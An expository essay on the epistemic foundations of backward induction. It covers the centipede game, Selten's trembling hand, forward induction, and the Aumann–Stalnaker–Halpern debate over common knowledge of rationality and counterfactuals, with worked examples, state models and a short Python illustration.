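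The economist Ken Binmore was one of the first to press this objection. His *Rationality and Backward Induction* argues that a rational player stays on the predicted path because of what would happen if she left it. Leaving it would be evidence that she is irrational, and the other players would be foolish to ignore that when they replied. Binmore concludes that a model of a player has to cover irrational as well as rational behaviour. He aimed this criticism at Aumann's theorem about common knowledge of rationality, which has also led to a more formal dispute.

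Binmore also defends a Nash equilibrium that backward induction excludes. In this equilibrium, player 1 takes at once, but player 2 would pass with probability one third if he got to move. In the game above, passing would then give player 1 an expected payoff of 3 × ⅓ = 1, the same as taking, so passing would have been just as rational.

In *Rationality in Extensive-Form Games*, Reny (1992) imagines a book called "Theory of Games" that tells any reader what is rational in any situation, and asks whether it could ever recommend strategies other than those of backward induction. Suppose both players own a copy and it tells player 1 to take at the first move. If she passes, the book must still contain advice for player 2, who now knows that she hasn't followed it.

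In a more technical article of the same year, *Backward Induction, Normal Form Perfection and Explicable Equilibria*, Reny weakened the requirement that players choose rationally at every point, because such behaviour is hard to justify in parts of a game that players can reach only by violating the requirement. In *Rational Behaviour in Extensive-Form Games*, Reny (1995) adds that rationality cannot be common belief throughout every play of the game.

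Bicchieri (1989) complained in *Backward Induction without Common Knowledge* that game theorists had seldom analysed what the players must know. In the three-move game, player 2 takes if he is rational and knows that player 1 is rational. Player 1 takes at the first move if she is rational and knows both of these facts about him, and the argument requires nothing more.

Suppose player 2 also knows that player 1 is rational and knows these facts about him. He can work out that she will take at once, so a pass would contradict what he knows. Common knowledge of rationality includes this extra knowledge and all the higher levels of knowledge about it, so it can't hold after a pass. Backward induction works here if the players know a limited amount about each other, but becomes puzzling if they know more.

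Pettit and Sugden (1989), in *The Backward Induction Paradox*, discuss the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose several times between cooperating and defecting. Each does better in any single round by defecting, but mutual cooperation is better for both than mutual defection. Backward induction from a known last round implies that they should defect throughout. Pettit and Sugden find this implausible, because a player might cooperate early to show that she is willing to keep cooperating. The other might then copy her previous move for a while, a strategy known as tit-for-tat.

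Two years later, Robert Sugden took the criticism further in *Rational Choice* (1991). He considers a player who asks what would happen if she passed. If rationality is common knowledge, he argues, the question has no answer, because the other player would first have to explain the pass and no explanation is available. But to call taking rational is to claim that it has a higher expected payoff than passing, and we can't show that without an answer to her question.

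Sugden then tries replacing knowledge with belief, which a surprising move can overturn. He assumes that the players keep their common belief in rationality as long as it is consistent with what they have seen. Backward induction still implies that player 1 takes at once, so she must not expect to gain by passing. If player 2 thought the probability that she would pass again was above one third (one tenth in Sugden's own game), he would pass, and she should have passed too. The assumption therefore limits what he may expect from an opponent he now considers irrational, even though every premise was about rational players. Sugden concludes that assuming common belief in rationality also means assuming something about irrational behaviour.

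*Decision-making and the backward induction argument* (1999) replies to Pettit and Sugden. The usual argument requires players to believe that they will be rational in later rounds, but the paper reconstructs it with the weaker condition that they do not believe they will be irrational. This helps if a pass leaves player 2 with no opinion about the third move. If the pass convinces him that player 1 will probably pass again, he doesn't meet even the weaker condition.

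In *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, Dekel and Gul think game theorists understand the cause of the paradox but disagree on how to resolve it. The argument assumes that player 2 remains certain of player 1's rationality even at a point in the game which that certainty rules out. They compare this to assuming that two players in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma will choose alike, then keeping that assumption while one of them considers deviating.

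### Selten's answer: the hand slipped

One explanation of a surprising move, given in Reinhard Selten's 1975 paper, is that the player made a mistake. In his model, whenever a player chooses a move, there is a small probability that they make a different one by accident, so every point in the game has some chance of being reached. The model no longer excludes a pass but makes it unlikely, so we can use ordinary conditional probability.

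We can see the effect in the entry game, where the entrant stayed out because the incumbent would have fought. Suppose the entrant means to stay out but enters by mistake with probability *ε*. The incumbent's expected payoff is 2(1 − *ε*) − *ε* = 2 − 3*ε* if its rule is to fight, and 2(1 − *ε*) + *ε* = 2 − *ε* if its rule is to accommodate. Accommodating is better for any *ε* above zero, so the incumbent now has a reason to drop its empty threat.

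A set of strategies is trembling-hand perfect if it is the limit of equilibria in a series of games where every move has some probability of being made by mistake and those probabilities shrink to zero. In *Reexamination of the Perfectness Concept for Equilibrium Points in Extensive Games*, Selten made the errors at different decision points independent by treating each of a player's turns as the choice of a separate "agent" with that player's payoffs.

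If player 2 sees a pass in the three-move game, he attributes it to a slip by the agent who made the first move. A different agent will make the third move, and she still intends to take. With an error rate of 1 per cent, passing is worth 0.99(1) + 0.01(4) = 1.03 to player 2, so he takes. Player 1 can then expect only about 0.03 from passing, because she gains nothing unless player 2 slips. Both players' choices match backward induction and stay the same as the error rate shrinks to zero.

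David Kreps and Robert Wilson's *sequential equilibrium* is a related idea for games in which players may not know exactly where they are in the tree. It specifies players' beliefs as well as their strategies. Every move must be best given the beliefs, and at points that play doesn't reach, the beliefs must be the limits of those that small errors would produce as the errors shrink to zero. In the three-move game, player 2 always knows where he is, so sequential equilibrium again requires everyone to take.

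This conclusion depends on the errors being independent. Suppose instead that player 1 makes a mistake when she chooses a plan for the whole game. She means to take at once, but she occasionally ends up with "pass, then take" and half as often with "pass both times". Once she has passed, the probability that she will pass again is one third, however rare the mistakes are. Player 2 is then indifferent between taking and passing and may pass with probability one third, so Binmore's equilibrium survives these errors.

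In *Sequential Equilibria in Mixed Strategies*, Dilmé (2025) studies equilibria that we can approximate by changing the payoffs slightly and adding a small probability of "behavioral types", such as a program that always passes, whatever the payoffs. In games with generic payoffs, roughly those without coincidental ties, these are the same equilibria that survive small mistakes about whole plans, and the same ones that meet Reny's weakened requirement.

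In their own solution, Asheim and Brunnschweiler repeatedly remove strategies that cannot be best replies, while requiring players to treat the choices of different opponents as independent. If different people make the first and third moves, player 2 learns nothing about the third move from a pass at the first, and the procedure gives backward induction. If the same person makes both moves, player 2 may learn something about the third from the first, and passing can survive the procedure.

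Selten could have defended independence by stipulating that errors carry no information. The dissertation *The Role of Counterfactuals in the Foundations of Equilibrium Concepts* (1995) finds that the centipede game needs some such stipulation if backward induction is to be compatible with common knowledge that players maximise their payoffs. Deviations must be meaningless or unintentional. Otherwise the players must lack some knowledge, and how much depends on the length of the game.

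A different defence doesn't appeal to errors, but it still doesn't treat a player's past moves as evidence about her later ones. Baltag, Smets and Zvesper (2009), in *Keep "hoping" for rationality*, define a "dynamic" rationality whose meaning changes as players learn, so the claim that a player is rational can become true after the players have learned that it was false. Player 2 could then accept that player 1 was irrational at the first move and still expect her to choose rationally at the third. This makes his expectation consistent, but it doesn't show that the expectation is likely to be right.

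### A passing fault or a different program?

If player 1 is a program, it may have passed because a bit in memory flipped just before the output, affecting nothing else. This is close to what Selten has in mind, and the program's next move will probably be the usual one. But the machine might instead be running a program that always passes, in which case it will pass again.

Suppose player 2 starts with a probability of 0.99 that his opponent is a program that takes at every turn but makes an error 1 per cent of the time, independently at each move. He gives the remaining 0.01 to a program that always passes. After one pass, Bayes' rule gives

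*P*(always passes | one pass) = 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.50

*P*(second pass | one pass) ≈ 0.50 × 1 + 0.50 × 0.01 ≈ 0.51

The two explanations are almost equally likely, because a rare program that always passes produces about as many passes as a common program that rarely passes. Player 2 now expects about 2.52 from passing (0.51 × 4 + 0.49 × 1, with rounded probabilities) and 2 from taking, so he should pass. If independent errors were the only possible explanation, he should take. Before the game, the probability that player 1 would take at the first move was at least 98 per cent under both models.

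The more reliable the machine is, the more strongly a pass suggests that it runs different code. Cutting the error rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent raises the probability of the always-pass program after one pass from 0.50 to 0.91. Errors also become rarer in Selten's limit, but it leaves out other programs, so the expected chance of a second pass falls to zero. If player 2 gives an always-pass program even a small fixed probability, that chance approaches one in the same limit. At the original error rate, a prior probability of about 0.005 for that program is enough for player 2 to pass.

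Even the right program may make errors that are not independent. If it reads its payoffs from a damaged memory cell on both turns, one fault can cause both passes. Player 2 should then treat the fault much as it would treat different code. Reloading the program before each move would make independent errors more plausible.

This approach is close to the one in Rosenthal's 1981 paper. He recommended that players assign subjective probabilities to every later choice in the game and then work backwards from the last move, as a person would in a decision problem with no opponents. Player 2 therefore doesn't have to be sure that player 1 will take at the third move.

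The calculation also affects what player 1's programmer should write. If player 2 responds to a pass by passing, a program that passes first and then takes gets about 3, while the ordinary program gets 1. But if every programmer who would have written the ordinary program wrote this one instead, player 2 could infer almost nothing from a pass. He would put the chance of a second pass at about 0.02, expect 1.06 from passing, and take. The new program would then get 0 whenever it passed, and its programmer would have done better with the ordinary one.

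Neither program is therefore the right one for all of these programmers to submit. In equilibrium, about 2 per cent of their programs would pass at the first move, by error or by design, and player 2 would pass about a third of the time. Deterministic programs can produce these proportions only if they differ from one another. Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Wilson used similar reasoning in 1982 to show that cooperation can be rational in a repeated prisoner's dilemma of known length, as long as one player might be committed to tit-for-tat.

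### A move made on purpose

Player 2 could also assume that the pass was deliberate and ask what a rational opponent would have hoped to gain from it. Game theorists call this *forward induction* because it uses earlier moves to predict later ones.

For example, suppose player 1 can keep 2 or enter a second stage, in which she and player 2 choose Left or Right at the same time. They get (3, 1) if both choose Left, (1, 3) if both choose Right, and nothing if they choose differently. If she enters and plans to choose Right, she can get at most 1, less than the 2 she gave up. Player 2 should therefore conclude that she plans to choose Left, and choose Left too. If he instead treats her entry as a slip unrelated to her next move, he learns nothing from it about that move and can go on expecting Right.

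In the three-move game, player 2 uses forward induction to infer that player 1 passed because she hoped he would pass too and let her take 3. Passing at both turns is never her best plan, since she would always do at least as well by taking at her second turn. He therefore expects her to take at the third move, so he takes at the second. If she foresees this, she takes at the first.

The result is the same as with backward induction, but Selten's player 2 thinks the pass was a mistake, whereas this player 2 thinks player 1 passed on purpose and misjudged how he would reply. Battigalli (1997) generalizes the agreement by proving that extensive-form rationalizability leads to the same play as backward induction in generic games of perfect information. David Pearce introduced this method of eliminating strategies, and Battigalli describes it in terms of a hierarchy of hypotheses that all the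 players share and use to revise their beliefs.

John Harsanyi and Selten reject forward induction in their work on choosing between equilibria. Hillas and Kohlberg note this and disagree with them. Applying forward induction to programs means assuming that somebody designed the strange move to earn a higher payoff. A program that always passes doesn't fit this assumption, no matter how common such programs are.

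We can include the possibility that the first pass was deliberate in the earlier calculation, rather than assume that it was. Let the prior probabilities be 0.97 for the program that takes, 0.02 for one that passes first and then takes, and 0.01 for the one that always passes. The first two make errors 1 per cent of the time. After one pass, the chance of another is now about 0.26, so player 2 expects only 1.78 from passing and should take, which reverses his earlier decision.

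In the published version of *Rationality and backward induction* (1997), Binmore argues that the right interpretation of the counterfactuals depends on context that the formal models leave out. In this example, the context is how often the machine fails, whether its faults persist, and what other programs it might be running. Player 2 needs to know all of this to choose his reply, but two games with identical trees can differ on every one of these points.

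## Does common knowledge of rationality force the backward-induction outcome?

Game theorists usually try to do without that kind of context. Apt and Simon list a standard assumption used instead, that the players are rational and their rationality is common knowledge. This means everyone knows that the players are rational, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If this assumption settled how players should respond to a surprising move, we wouldn't need to know how often a machine fails or what else it might be running.

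Dekel and Gul list papers with apparently contradictory conclusions about common knowledge of rationality. Some find that it implies backward induction, others that it is problematic or even inconsistent in games with several moves, and others that the standard models are incomplete. In *Substantive Rationality and Backward Induction*, the computer scientist Joseph Halpern describes a round table at a 1998 conference where Robert Aumann stated a theorem that common knowledge of substantive rationality implies the backward-induction solution, and Robert Stalnaker stated a theorem that it does not. Both had correct proofs and were apparently using the same definitions. Halpern traced the difference to how they interpreted a counterfactual.

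### States and knowledge

The theorems need a model of what the players know. *Epistemic Game Theory* (Pacuit and Roy 2012) presents a small game for this purpose in its account of Halpern's work. Ann moves first and third, and Bob moves second. On each turn, the player can go down, which ends the game, or across.

| How the game ends | Ann gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Ann goes down at the first turn | 2 | 2 |
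| Bob goes down at the second turn | 1 | 1 |
| Ann goes down at the third turn | 0 | 0 |
| Ann goes across at the third turn | 3 | 3 |

By backward induction, Ann would go across at the third turn, since 3 is better than 0. Bob should therefore go across at the second turn, where he chooses between 3 and 1, and Ann should go across at the first, where she chooses between 3 and 2. The players always get the same payoff, so neither could gain by misleading the other.

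A model of the game is a set of states, each of which gives both players' full strategies. This one has five states.

| State | Ann, first turn | Bob, second turn | Ann, third turn | States Bob considers possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ω*₁ | Down | Down | Across | *ω*₁ |
| *ω*₂ | Across | Down | Across | *ω*₂, *ω*₃ |
| *ω*₃ | Across | Down | Down | *ω*₂, *ω*₃ |
| *ω*₄ | Across | Across | Across | *ω*₄ |
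| *ω*₅ | Across | Across | Down | *ω*₅ |

Ann always knows which state she is in, but Bob can't tell *ω*₂ from *ω*₃. The last column gives a knowledge partition, which divides the states into non-overlapping groups called cells. We write [*ω*]ᵢ for the cell of player *i*'s partition that contains *ω*. An event is a set of states, and player *i* knows the event *E* at *ω* if every state in [*ω*]ᵢ belongs to *E*. At *ω*₂, for example, Bob knows that Ann goes across at the first turn, because she does so at both *ω*₂ and *ω*₃, but he doesn't know what she would do at the third. Players always know their own strategies, so Bob's move is the same throughout each of his cells.

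To find what is common knowledge at a state, we collect every state that some player considers possible there, then every state that some player considers possible at one of those, and so on until we find no new ones. An event is common knowledge if it contains all the states we collected. From *ω*₂ we collect *ω*₂ and *ω*₃, so at *ω*₂ it is common knowledge that Bob would go down, but Ann's move at the third turn is not. From *ω*₁ we collect only *ω*₁, so both strategies are common knowledge there.

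This kind of knowledge is much stronger than everyday knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) calls it hard information, meaning that it is always true and that nothing a player learns later can overturn it. Soft information is closer to ordinary belief, because it may be false and the player may give it up.

### Aumann's theorem

Let *h*ᵢᵛ(*s*) be player *i*'s payoff if play starts at the point *v* and follows the strategies *s*. Player *i* is rational at *v* in the state *ω* if there is no other strategy that he knows would give him more from *v* onwards. In symbols, for every other strategy *t*ᵢ there must be some state *ω*′ in [*ω*]ᵢ such that

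*h*ᵢᵛ(*s*(*ω*′)) ≥ *h*ᵢᵛ(*t*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ(*ω*′))

where *s*(*ω*′) are the players' strategies at *ω*′ and *s*₋ᵢ(*ω*′) are those of everyone except *i*. This is an undemanding standard, since a player fails it only if he is certain that he could do better.

A player is substantively rational if he is rational at each of his decision points, whether or not play reaches it. *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* applies this test using what the player knows in the actual state. At *ω*₁, for example, Ann goes down at once and Bob never moves. But he knows Ann would go across at the third turn, so he knows that going across at the second would give him 3 instead of 1. His strategy is to go down there, so he isn't substantively rational.

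Aumann's theorem covers finite games with perfect information in which no two endings give a player the same payoff. If substantive rationality is common knowledge at a state, the players' strategies there lead to the backward-induction outcome. The proof works backwards from the last moves, as Ann and Bob's game illustrates.

Suppose substantive rationality is common knowledge at *ω*, and let *R* be the set of states reachable from *ω*. Both players are then substantively rational at every state in *R*. At the third turn, Ann gets 3 by going across and 0 by going down, whatever Bob's strategy, so at every state in *R* her strategy must be to go across at that turn.

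At any state in *R*, every state Bob considers possible is also in *R*, because we built *R* that way. He therefore knows that Ann would go across at the third turn, which makes going across worth 3 to him and going down worth 1. Since he is rational at the second turn, he must go across. By the same reasoning, Ann knows that Bob would go across, so she goes across at the first turn to get 3 instead of 2.

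In a larger game, we repeat this step for each decision point *v*. If everyone follows backward induction after *v* at all states in *R*, the player at *v* knows this at those states. The backward-induction move gives him strictly more than any other move at every state he considers possible, so a rational player makes it. In the five-state model, substantive rationality is common knowledge only at *ω*₄, where both players go across at every turn.

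The proof never uses the assumption that a player acted rationally before *v*. Balkenborg and Winter, in *A necessary and sufficient epistemic condition for playing backward induction*, identify the rationality condition that is necessary and sufficient for the backward-induction outcome in Aumann's framework. Each player has to know that the players are rational at later decision points, but doesn't have to know that they were rational at earlier ones.

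### What Ann would do and what Bob would think

Aumann counts Bob as irrational at *ω*₁ because he knows that Ann would go across at the third turn. But at *ω*₁ he also knows that she goes down at the first turn. If she went across instead, Bob would learn that he had been certain of something false, and he might then doubt his other beliefs about her.

Stalnaker's objection depends on distinguishing two counterfactuals. The first is that if play reached the third turn, Ann would go across. The second is that if Ann went across at the first turn, Bob would still be certain that she would go across at the third. The first can be true, and even common knowledge, while the second is false.

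The difference is easy to see if the players are programs. Here `belief` gives the probability Bob assigns to Ann's going across at the third turn:

```
def ann(turn):
    return "Down" if turn == 1 else "Across"

def belief(ann_first_move):
    if ann_first_move is None:      # before the game
        return 1.0
    return 0.2                      # after seeing "Across"

def bob(ann_first_move):
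    p = belief(ann_first_move)
    return "Across" if 3 * p > 1 else "Down"
```

Calling `ann(3)` returns "Across", so Ann's program would go across at the third turn. Before the game, Bob's program assigns this probability 1. But if it receives "Across" as Ann's first move, it lowers the probability to 0.2, perhaps because it treats the move as evidence that the machine isn't running the expected program. Going across is then worth only 0.6 to Bob, so his program returns "Down".

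All of these are counterfactuals about inputs, so we can find the answers by calling the functions, and Aumann and Stalnaker needn't disagree about them. They disagree about whether to judge Bob's move by the 1.0 that his program assigns before the game or the 0.2 it would assign when it had to move. We can't determine by running the program which number to use or whether 0.2 is a reasonable estimate.

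Stalnaker (1996), in *Knowledge, Belief and Counterfactual Reasoning in Games*, makes a similar distinction for games with more than two players. Even if one player's choice has no influence on another's, a third player who learns of the first choice may treat it as evidence about the second. He thinks only someone who confuses causal with evidential reasoning would generally rule this out. Similarly, Ann's first move might not affect what her program does at the third turn, but Bob can still learn something about the program from it.

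Stalnaker also objects that partitions leave no room for players to revise their beliefs. In the five-state model, for example, Bob cannot have the state of mind he has at *ω*₁ and be wrong about Ann. Stalnaker compares these players to Cartesian sceptics, who are certain only of necessary truths and of their own states of mind. Such a player couldn't be certain that an opponent was rational unless the opponent's rationality were a necessary truth.

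His own models let players hold false beliefs and rank the possibilities they currently reject. For example, a player considers three worlds, *x*, *y* and *z*. He believes that *x* is actual, but would believe *y* if he learned that *x* was not. If the player is Bob, *x* could be the world where Ann goes down at once but would go across at the third turn. In *y* she goes across at both turns, and in *z* she goes across at the first turn and down at the third. If Ann unexpectedly goes across at the first turn, Bob goes across too if he ranks *y* above *z*, and goes down if he ranks *z* above *y*. His beliefs before the game are the same under either ranking, and they are correct if *x* is actual.

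### Halpern's selection function

Halpern (2000) built a model in which both theorems hold. It keeps Aumann's partitions but adds a selection function *f*, like the one in the Stalnaker-Lewis account of counterfactuals. For a state *ω* and a decision point *v*, *f*(*ω*, *v*) is the closest state to *ω* in which play reaches *v*. The function has to meet the first three of these conditions, and the fourth is optional:

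| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Play reaches *v* in the selected state. | *v* lies on the path of *s*(*f*(*ω*, *v*)) |
| F2 | If play already reaches *v*, the selected state is the actual one. | If *v* lies on the path of *s*(*ω*), then *f*(*ω*, *v*) = *ω* |
| F3 | Everyone would do the same from *v* onwards as in the actual state. | *s*(*f*(*ω*, *v*)) and *s*(*ω*) agree from *v* onwards |
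| F4 | Reaching *v* gives no player new doubts about play from *v* onwards. | For every *ω*′ in [*f*(*ω*, *v*)]ᵢ there is an *ω*″ in [*ω*]ᵢ such that *s*(*ω*′) and *s*(*ω*″) agree from *v* onwards |

On Stalnaker's reading, a player is substantively rational at *ω* if, for each of his decision points *v*, he is rational at *v* in the state *f*(*ω*, *v*). Aumann instead judges him at *v* by what he knows at *ω*. The two tests can differ only at points that play doesn't reach in *ω*, because F2 requires *f*(*ω*, *v*) = *ω* whenever play reaches *v*.

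At *ω*₁, Ann goes down and both players get 2. Play reaches the first turn, so we judge Ann there by what she knows at *ω*₁. She knows that Bob would go down, so going across would give her 1, and she is right to take 2.

Suppose *ω*₂ is the closest state in which play reaches the second turn. This satisfies F3, because at both *ω*₁ and *ω*₂ Bob goes down and Ann would go across at the third turn. But at *ω*₂ Bob also considers *ω*₃ possible, where Ann would go down at the third turn. Going across would give him 3 if Ann then went across and 0 if she went down, while going down gives him 1 either way. He doesn't know that he could do better by going across, so going down is rational.

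For the third turn, the closest state is *ω*₄, where Ann goes across, which is her best move. Both players are therefore substantively rational at *ω*₁ on Stalnaker's reading. Each considers only *ω*₁ possible there, so their rationality is common knowledge. Yet they get 2 each, instead of the 3 each that backward induction would give them.

Aumann's proof fails at Bob's turn. It assumes that every state Bob considers possible when we judge his move is in *R*. At *ω*₁, *R* contains only *ω*₁, but we judge his move at *ω*₂, where he considers *ω*₃ possible. F4 rules this out because F4 would require Ann to go down at the third turn in some state in Bob's cell at *ω*₁, and there is no such state.

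Adding F4 repairs the proof. Suppose everyone follows backward induction after *v* at all the states in *R*. For any *ω* in *R*, the player at *v* must be rational at *v* in *f*(*ω*, *v*). By F4, every state he considers possible in *f*(*ω*, *v*) matches, from *v* onwards, a state in *R* that he considers possible at *ω*. He therefore still knows that the later moves follow backward induction, so he makes the backward-induction move in *f*(*ω*, *v*). By F3, his strategy specifies the same move at *ω*.

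F4 allows a player to become more certain about later moves. Pacuit and Roy describe Aumann's theorem as the special case in which the converse of F4 also holds, so that what a player considers possible about later play stays the same.

Whether the players' rationality is common knowledge at *ω*₁ can depend on the choice of *f*. Suppose we add a sixth state, *ω*₆, with the same strategies as *ω*₂, except that Bob is certain of the state he is in. Both states satisfy F1 and F3 as candidates for the closest state to *ω*₁ in which play reaches the second turn. If we select *ω*₆, Bob still knows that Ann would go across at the third turn, so his strategy of going down is a mistake. The players' rationality is common knowledge at *ω*₁ only if we select *ω*₂, even though their strategies at *ω*₁ and the payoffs are the same in either case.

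At *ω*₂ Ann knows that Bob will go down, so by going across she gives up a payoff of 2 for a payoff of 1. Her move is therefore irrational, even though backward induction recommends it, and Bob may wonder whether she will act irrationally again. He is partly responsible for her mistake, because going across is a mistake only if he responds by going down.

Under Halpern's undemanding standard, the slightest doubt about what Ann would do at the third turn is enough to make Bob rational in the five-state model. He would need much more doubt if he maximised his expected payoff. If he thinks that Ann would go down at the third turn with probability *q*, going across is worth 3(1 − *q*) to him, which is less than the 1 he gets by going down only if *q* is above two thirds. He would therefore have to think it likely that Ann would give up 3 at her last turn.

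### Rational only where it moves

The economist Dov Samet had already criticized the standard models in *Hypothetical Knowledge and Games with Perfect Information* (1993). His game is essentially Ann and Bob's without the third turn, so both players get 3 if Bob goes across. One possible model of this game has a single state, in which Ann goes down and Bob's strategy is also to go down.

Bob never moves in this state, so the event that he goes down and the event that he goes across are both empty. Yet in the model, "if Bob had the move, he would go down" is true and "if Bob had the move, he would go across" is false. We can't derive this difference from the events, because both are empty. Samet concludes that the standard model takes strategies as basic and leaves such conditionals unexplained. The model can express that Ann knows Bob's strategy, but not that she knows he would act irrationally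 if he had the move, which is the obvious reason for her to go down.

Samet's own model assigns each state only the moves that the players actually make. It then adds *hypothetical knowledge*, written *K*ᵢᴴ(*E*), which is the event that player *i* thinks she would know *E* if hypothesis *H* were true. A player's strategy is now defined as what she thinks she would do at each of her turns, rather than being a basic element of the model.

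Several axioms govern hypothetical knowledge. A player knows what her own hypotheses are. Under the hypothesis *H*, she would not think that *H* was false. If she already considers *H* possible, she would know exactly what she knows now if *H* were true. In a partition model, the hypothesis moves her from her present cell to one that contains at least one state where *H* is true. If her present cell already contains such a state, she stays there. This mapping resembles Halpern's selection function, except that it takes a player from one state of mind to another.

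Samet calls a player rational at a state if every move she makes there is rational. A move is irrational if, for some number *x*, she knows it will give her less than *x* and thinks another move would give her at least *x*. Moves she would make at turns that don't arise at that state don't affect whether she is rational.

With this definition, common knowledge of rationality is compatible with Ann's going down. She thinks Bob would go down if she went across, so she expects 2 from going down and 1 from going across. Bob counts as rational because he never moves. The players can follow any equilibrium path, provided they think a deviation would lead to the play that the equilibrium strategies prescribe. In the entry game, for example, the entrant can stay out because it expects a price war, and both firms count as rational even though the incumbent's threat is empty.

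Samet recovers backward induction by replacing common knowledge with what he calls common hypothesis. In the three-move centipede game from the last section, this means player 1 thinks that if she passed, player 2 would think that if he passed too, she would move rationally at the third turn. In general, each hypothesis in the chain is that play reaches the next decision point on the way to the one in question. Samet proves that if there is common hypothesis of rational behaviour at every decision point, the players follow the backward-induction path.

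He also proves that, under the same condition, it is common hypothesis that not all the players would be rational if play left that path. If player 1 passed in the centipede game, player 2 would therefore think that somebody had acted irrationally, but would still expect player 1 to move rationally at the third turn. These beliefs are consistent because they concern different moves, but the second is a further assumption that doesn't follow from common knowledge of rationality on the path.

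### Beliefs that survive a surprise

Alexandru Baltag, Sonja Smets and Jonathan Zvesper derive backward induction from the "dynamic" rationality mentioned in the last section, which doesn't count a player's earlier mistakes. As in Stalnaker's models, their players rank possibilities by plausibility and revise their beliefs as they watch the game. Players don't begin with hard information about anyone's future moves, so Bob can't start out with the certainty he has at *ω*₁. When play reaches a point in the game, everyone learns this and rules out the possibilities in which play doesn't reach it.

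A belief is *stable* if it survives everything a player could learn during the game. Baltag, Smets and Zvesper show that the players reach the backward-induction outcome if they are rational and it is common knowledge that they have a stable belief in one another's rationality.

The condition assumes that even at unreached points, the most plausible continuation is one in which the remaining choices are rational. In Ann and Bob's game, Ann is rational at the third turn in world *y* but not in world *z*, so once play has reached Bob's turn, he must find *y* more plausible than *z*. He therefore goes across, and Ann, who can work this out, goes across at the first turn.

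The economist Andrés Perea directly assumes that players believe, at every point in the game, that their opponents will choose rationally from then on, and that there is common belief in this. He calls it belief in the opponents' future rationality. In games with perfect information and no ties, the assumption leads to the backward-induction strategies. It resembles Balkenborg and Winter's condition, but Perea's players have beliefs at each point in the game and may change them after a surprise.

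Perea's condition lets a player explain a past move however he likes. After a pass in the centipede game, player 2 can think that player 1 slipped, that she misjudged him or that she wasn't thinking at all. But he must still expect her to take at the third turn. This would rule out the player in the last section who, after one pass, thought another pass was about as likely as not. The stable-belief condition excludes him for the same reason.

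According to Pacuit and Roy, the dominant view in 2012 used a different condition, rationality together with common strong belief in rationality. A player strongly believes something if he keeps believing it until he learns something that contradicts it. In Ann and Bob's game, Ann might rationally go across at the first turn if she hoped that Bob would do the same. Bob can therefore keep believing that she is rational, and he should expect her to go across again. This is the forward-induction reasoning of the last section.

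Strong belief in rationality and belief in future rationality can allow different strategies when a surprising move cannot be rational. Suppose that taking at the first turn of the centipede game gave player 1 a payoff of 5 instead of 1. Passing could then give her at most 3, so it would be irrational whatever she believed about player 2. If she passed anyway, strong belief would no longer require player 2 to think she is rational, so he could expect anything at the third turn and might pass himself. On Perea's condition and that of Baltag, Smets and Zvesper, he would still have to expect her to take at the third turn, so he would take at the second. Player 1 takes at once under all three conditions, so the outcome is the same, but only strong belief allows player 2's strategy to differ from backward induction.

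## May the other players' choices be held fixed while one player's choice is varied?

In the centipede game and in Ann and Bob's game, one player sees the other's unexpected move and can change his reply. When players move at the same time, nobody sees a deviation before choosing, so game theorists usually assume independence, meaning that the others' choices would stay the same if one player chose differently. This assumption seems harmless when the players are unconnected, but is harder to defend when a deterministic program plays against a copy of itself.

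The prisoner's dilemma is the usual test case. The table gives player 1's payoff first.

| | Player 2: Cooperate | Player 2: Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1: Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Player 1: Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

A strategy *s*ᵢ is a best reply to the others' strategies *s*₋ᵢ if, for every other strategy *t*ᵢ,

*u*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*t*ᵢ, *s*₋ᵢ)

The same *s*₋ᵢ appears on both sides, so the definition compares player 1's payoffs only within a column. If player 2 cooperates, she gets 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If he defects, she gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting is better whatever he does, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* says it "strictly dominates" cooperating. This argument never compares the 2 she gets if both cooperate with the 1 she gets if both defect, because those payoffs are in different columns.

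Howard, in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, lists three arguments for defecting: mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, defecting guarantees at least 1 while cooperating might yield 0, and defecting strictly dominates cooperating. He considers the third the most powerful. The first and third assume that the players choose independently. The second does not need that assumption, since a defector gets at least 1 even if the other player's choice somehow depends on hers. But this guarantee matters only to a player who thinks she might get 0 by cooperating. If she is certain that the other player would match her choice, cooperating guarantees her 2.

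Bonanno considers a player 1 who believes that player 2 will cooperate if she cooperates and defect if she defects, and who therefore cooperates. Bonanno starts from the definition that a choice is rational if it is best given the player's preferences and beliefs. By this definition, her choice is rational, and so were the choices of people who gave up their jobs because the radio preacher Harold Camping had predicted that the Rapture would take place on 21 May 2011. Anyone who calls player 1 irrational therefore has to find fault with her belief.

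### Independence as a condition on the closest states

The usual complaint is that player 1 thinks she can change player 2's choice by changing her own, although he chooses without seeing hers. Bonanno states the missing assumption as a condition on the selection function. Let *f*(*ω*, *x*) be the closest states to *ω* in which player *i* plays *x*, let *s*₋ᵢ(*ω*) be the others' strategies at *ω*, and let *B*ᵢ(*ω*) be the states that player *i* considers possible at *ω*. Since beliefs can be false, *B*ᵢ(*ω*) may not contain *ω*.

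| Version | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| **Objective** | If player *i* played *x*, the others would do what they actually do. | If *ω*′ is in *f*(*ω*, *x*), then *s*₋ᵢ(*ω*′) = *s*₋ᵢ(*ω*) |
| **Believed** | Player *i* believes that the objective version holds. | For every *ω*′ in *B*ᵢ(*ω*), if *ω*″ is in *f*(*ω*′, *x*), then *s*₋ᵢ(*ω*″) = *s*₋ᵢ(*ω*′) |

Only the believed version bears on whether a player is rational, as in Bonanno's example of the computer that copies its opponent's move.

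In 1987 Aumann defined rationality for simultaneous-move games in much the same way as in his later theorem on backward induction. In Bonanno's simplified version, a player is irrational if she believes that some other strategy would give her a higher payoff against the others' choices. The definition holds those choices fixed while her strategy varies, so it assumes the believed version of independence without mentioning counterfactuals. The economist Hyun Song Shin remarked that in such work the assumptions about counterfactuals are "buried implicitly in the discussion". According to Bonanno, only a handful of authors have made them explicit for simultaneous-move games.

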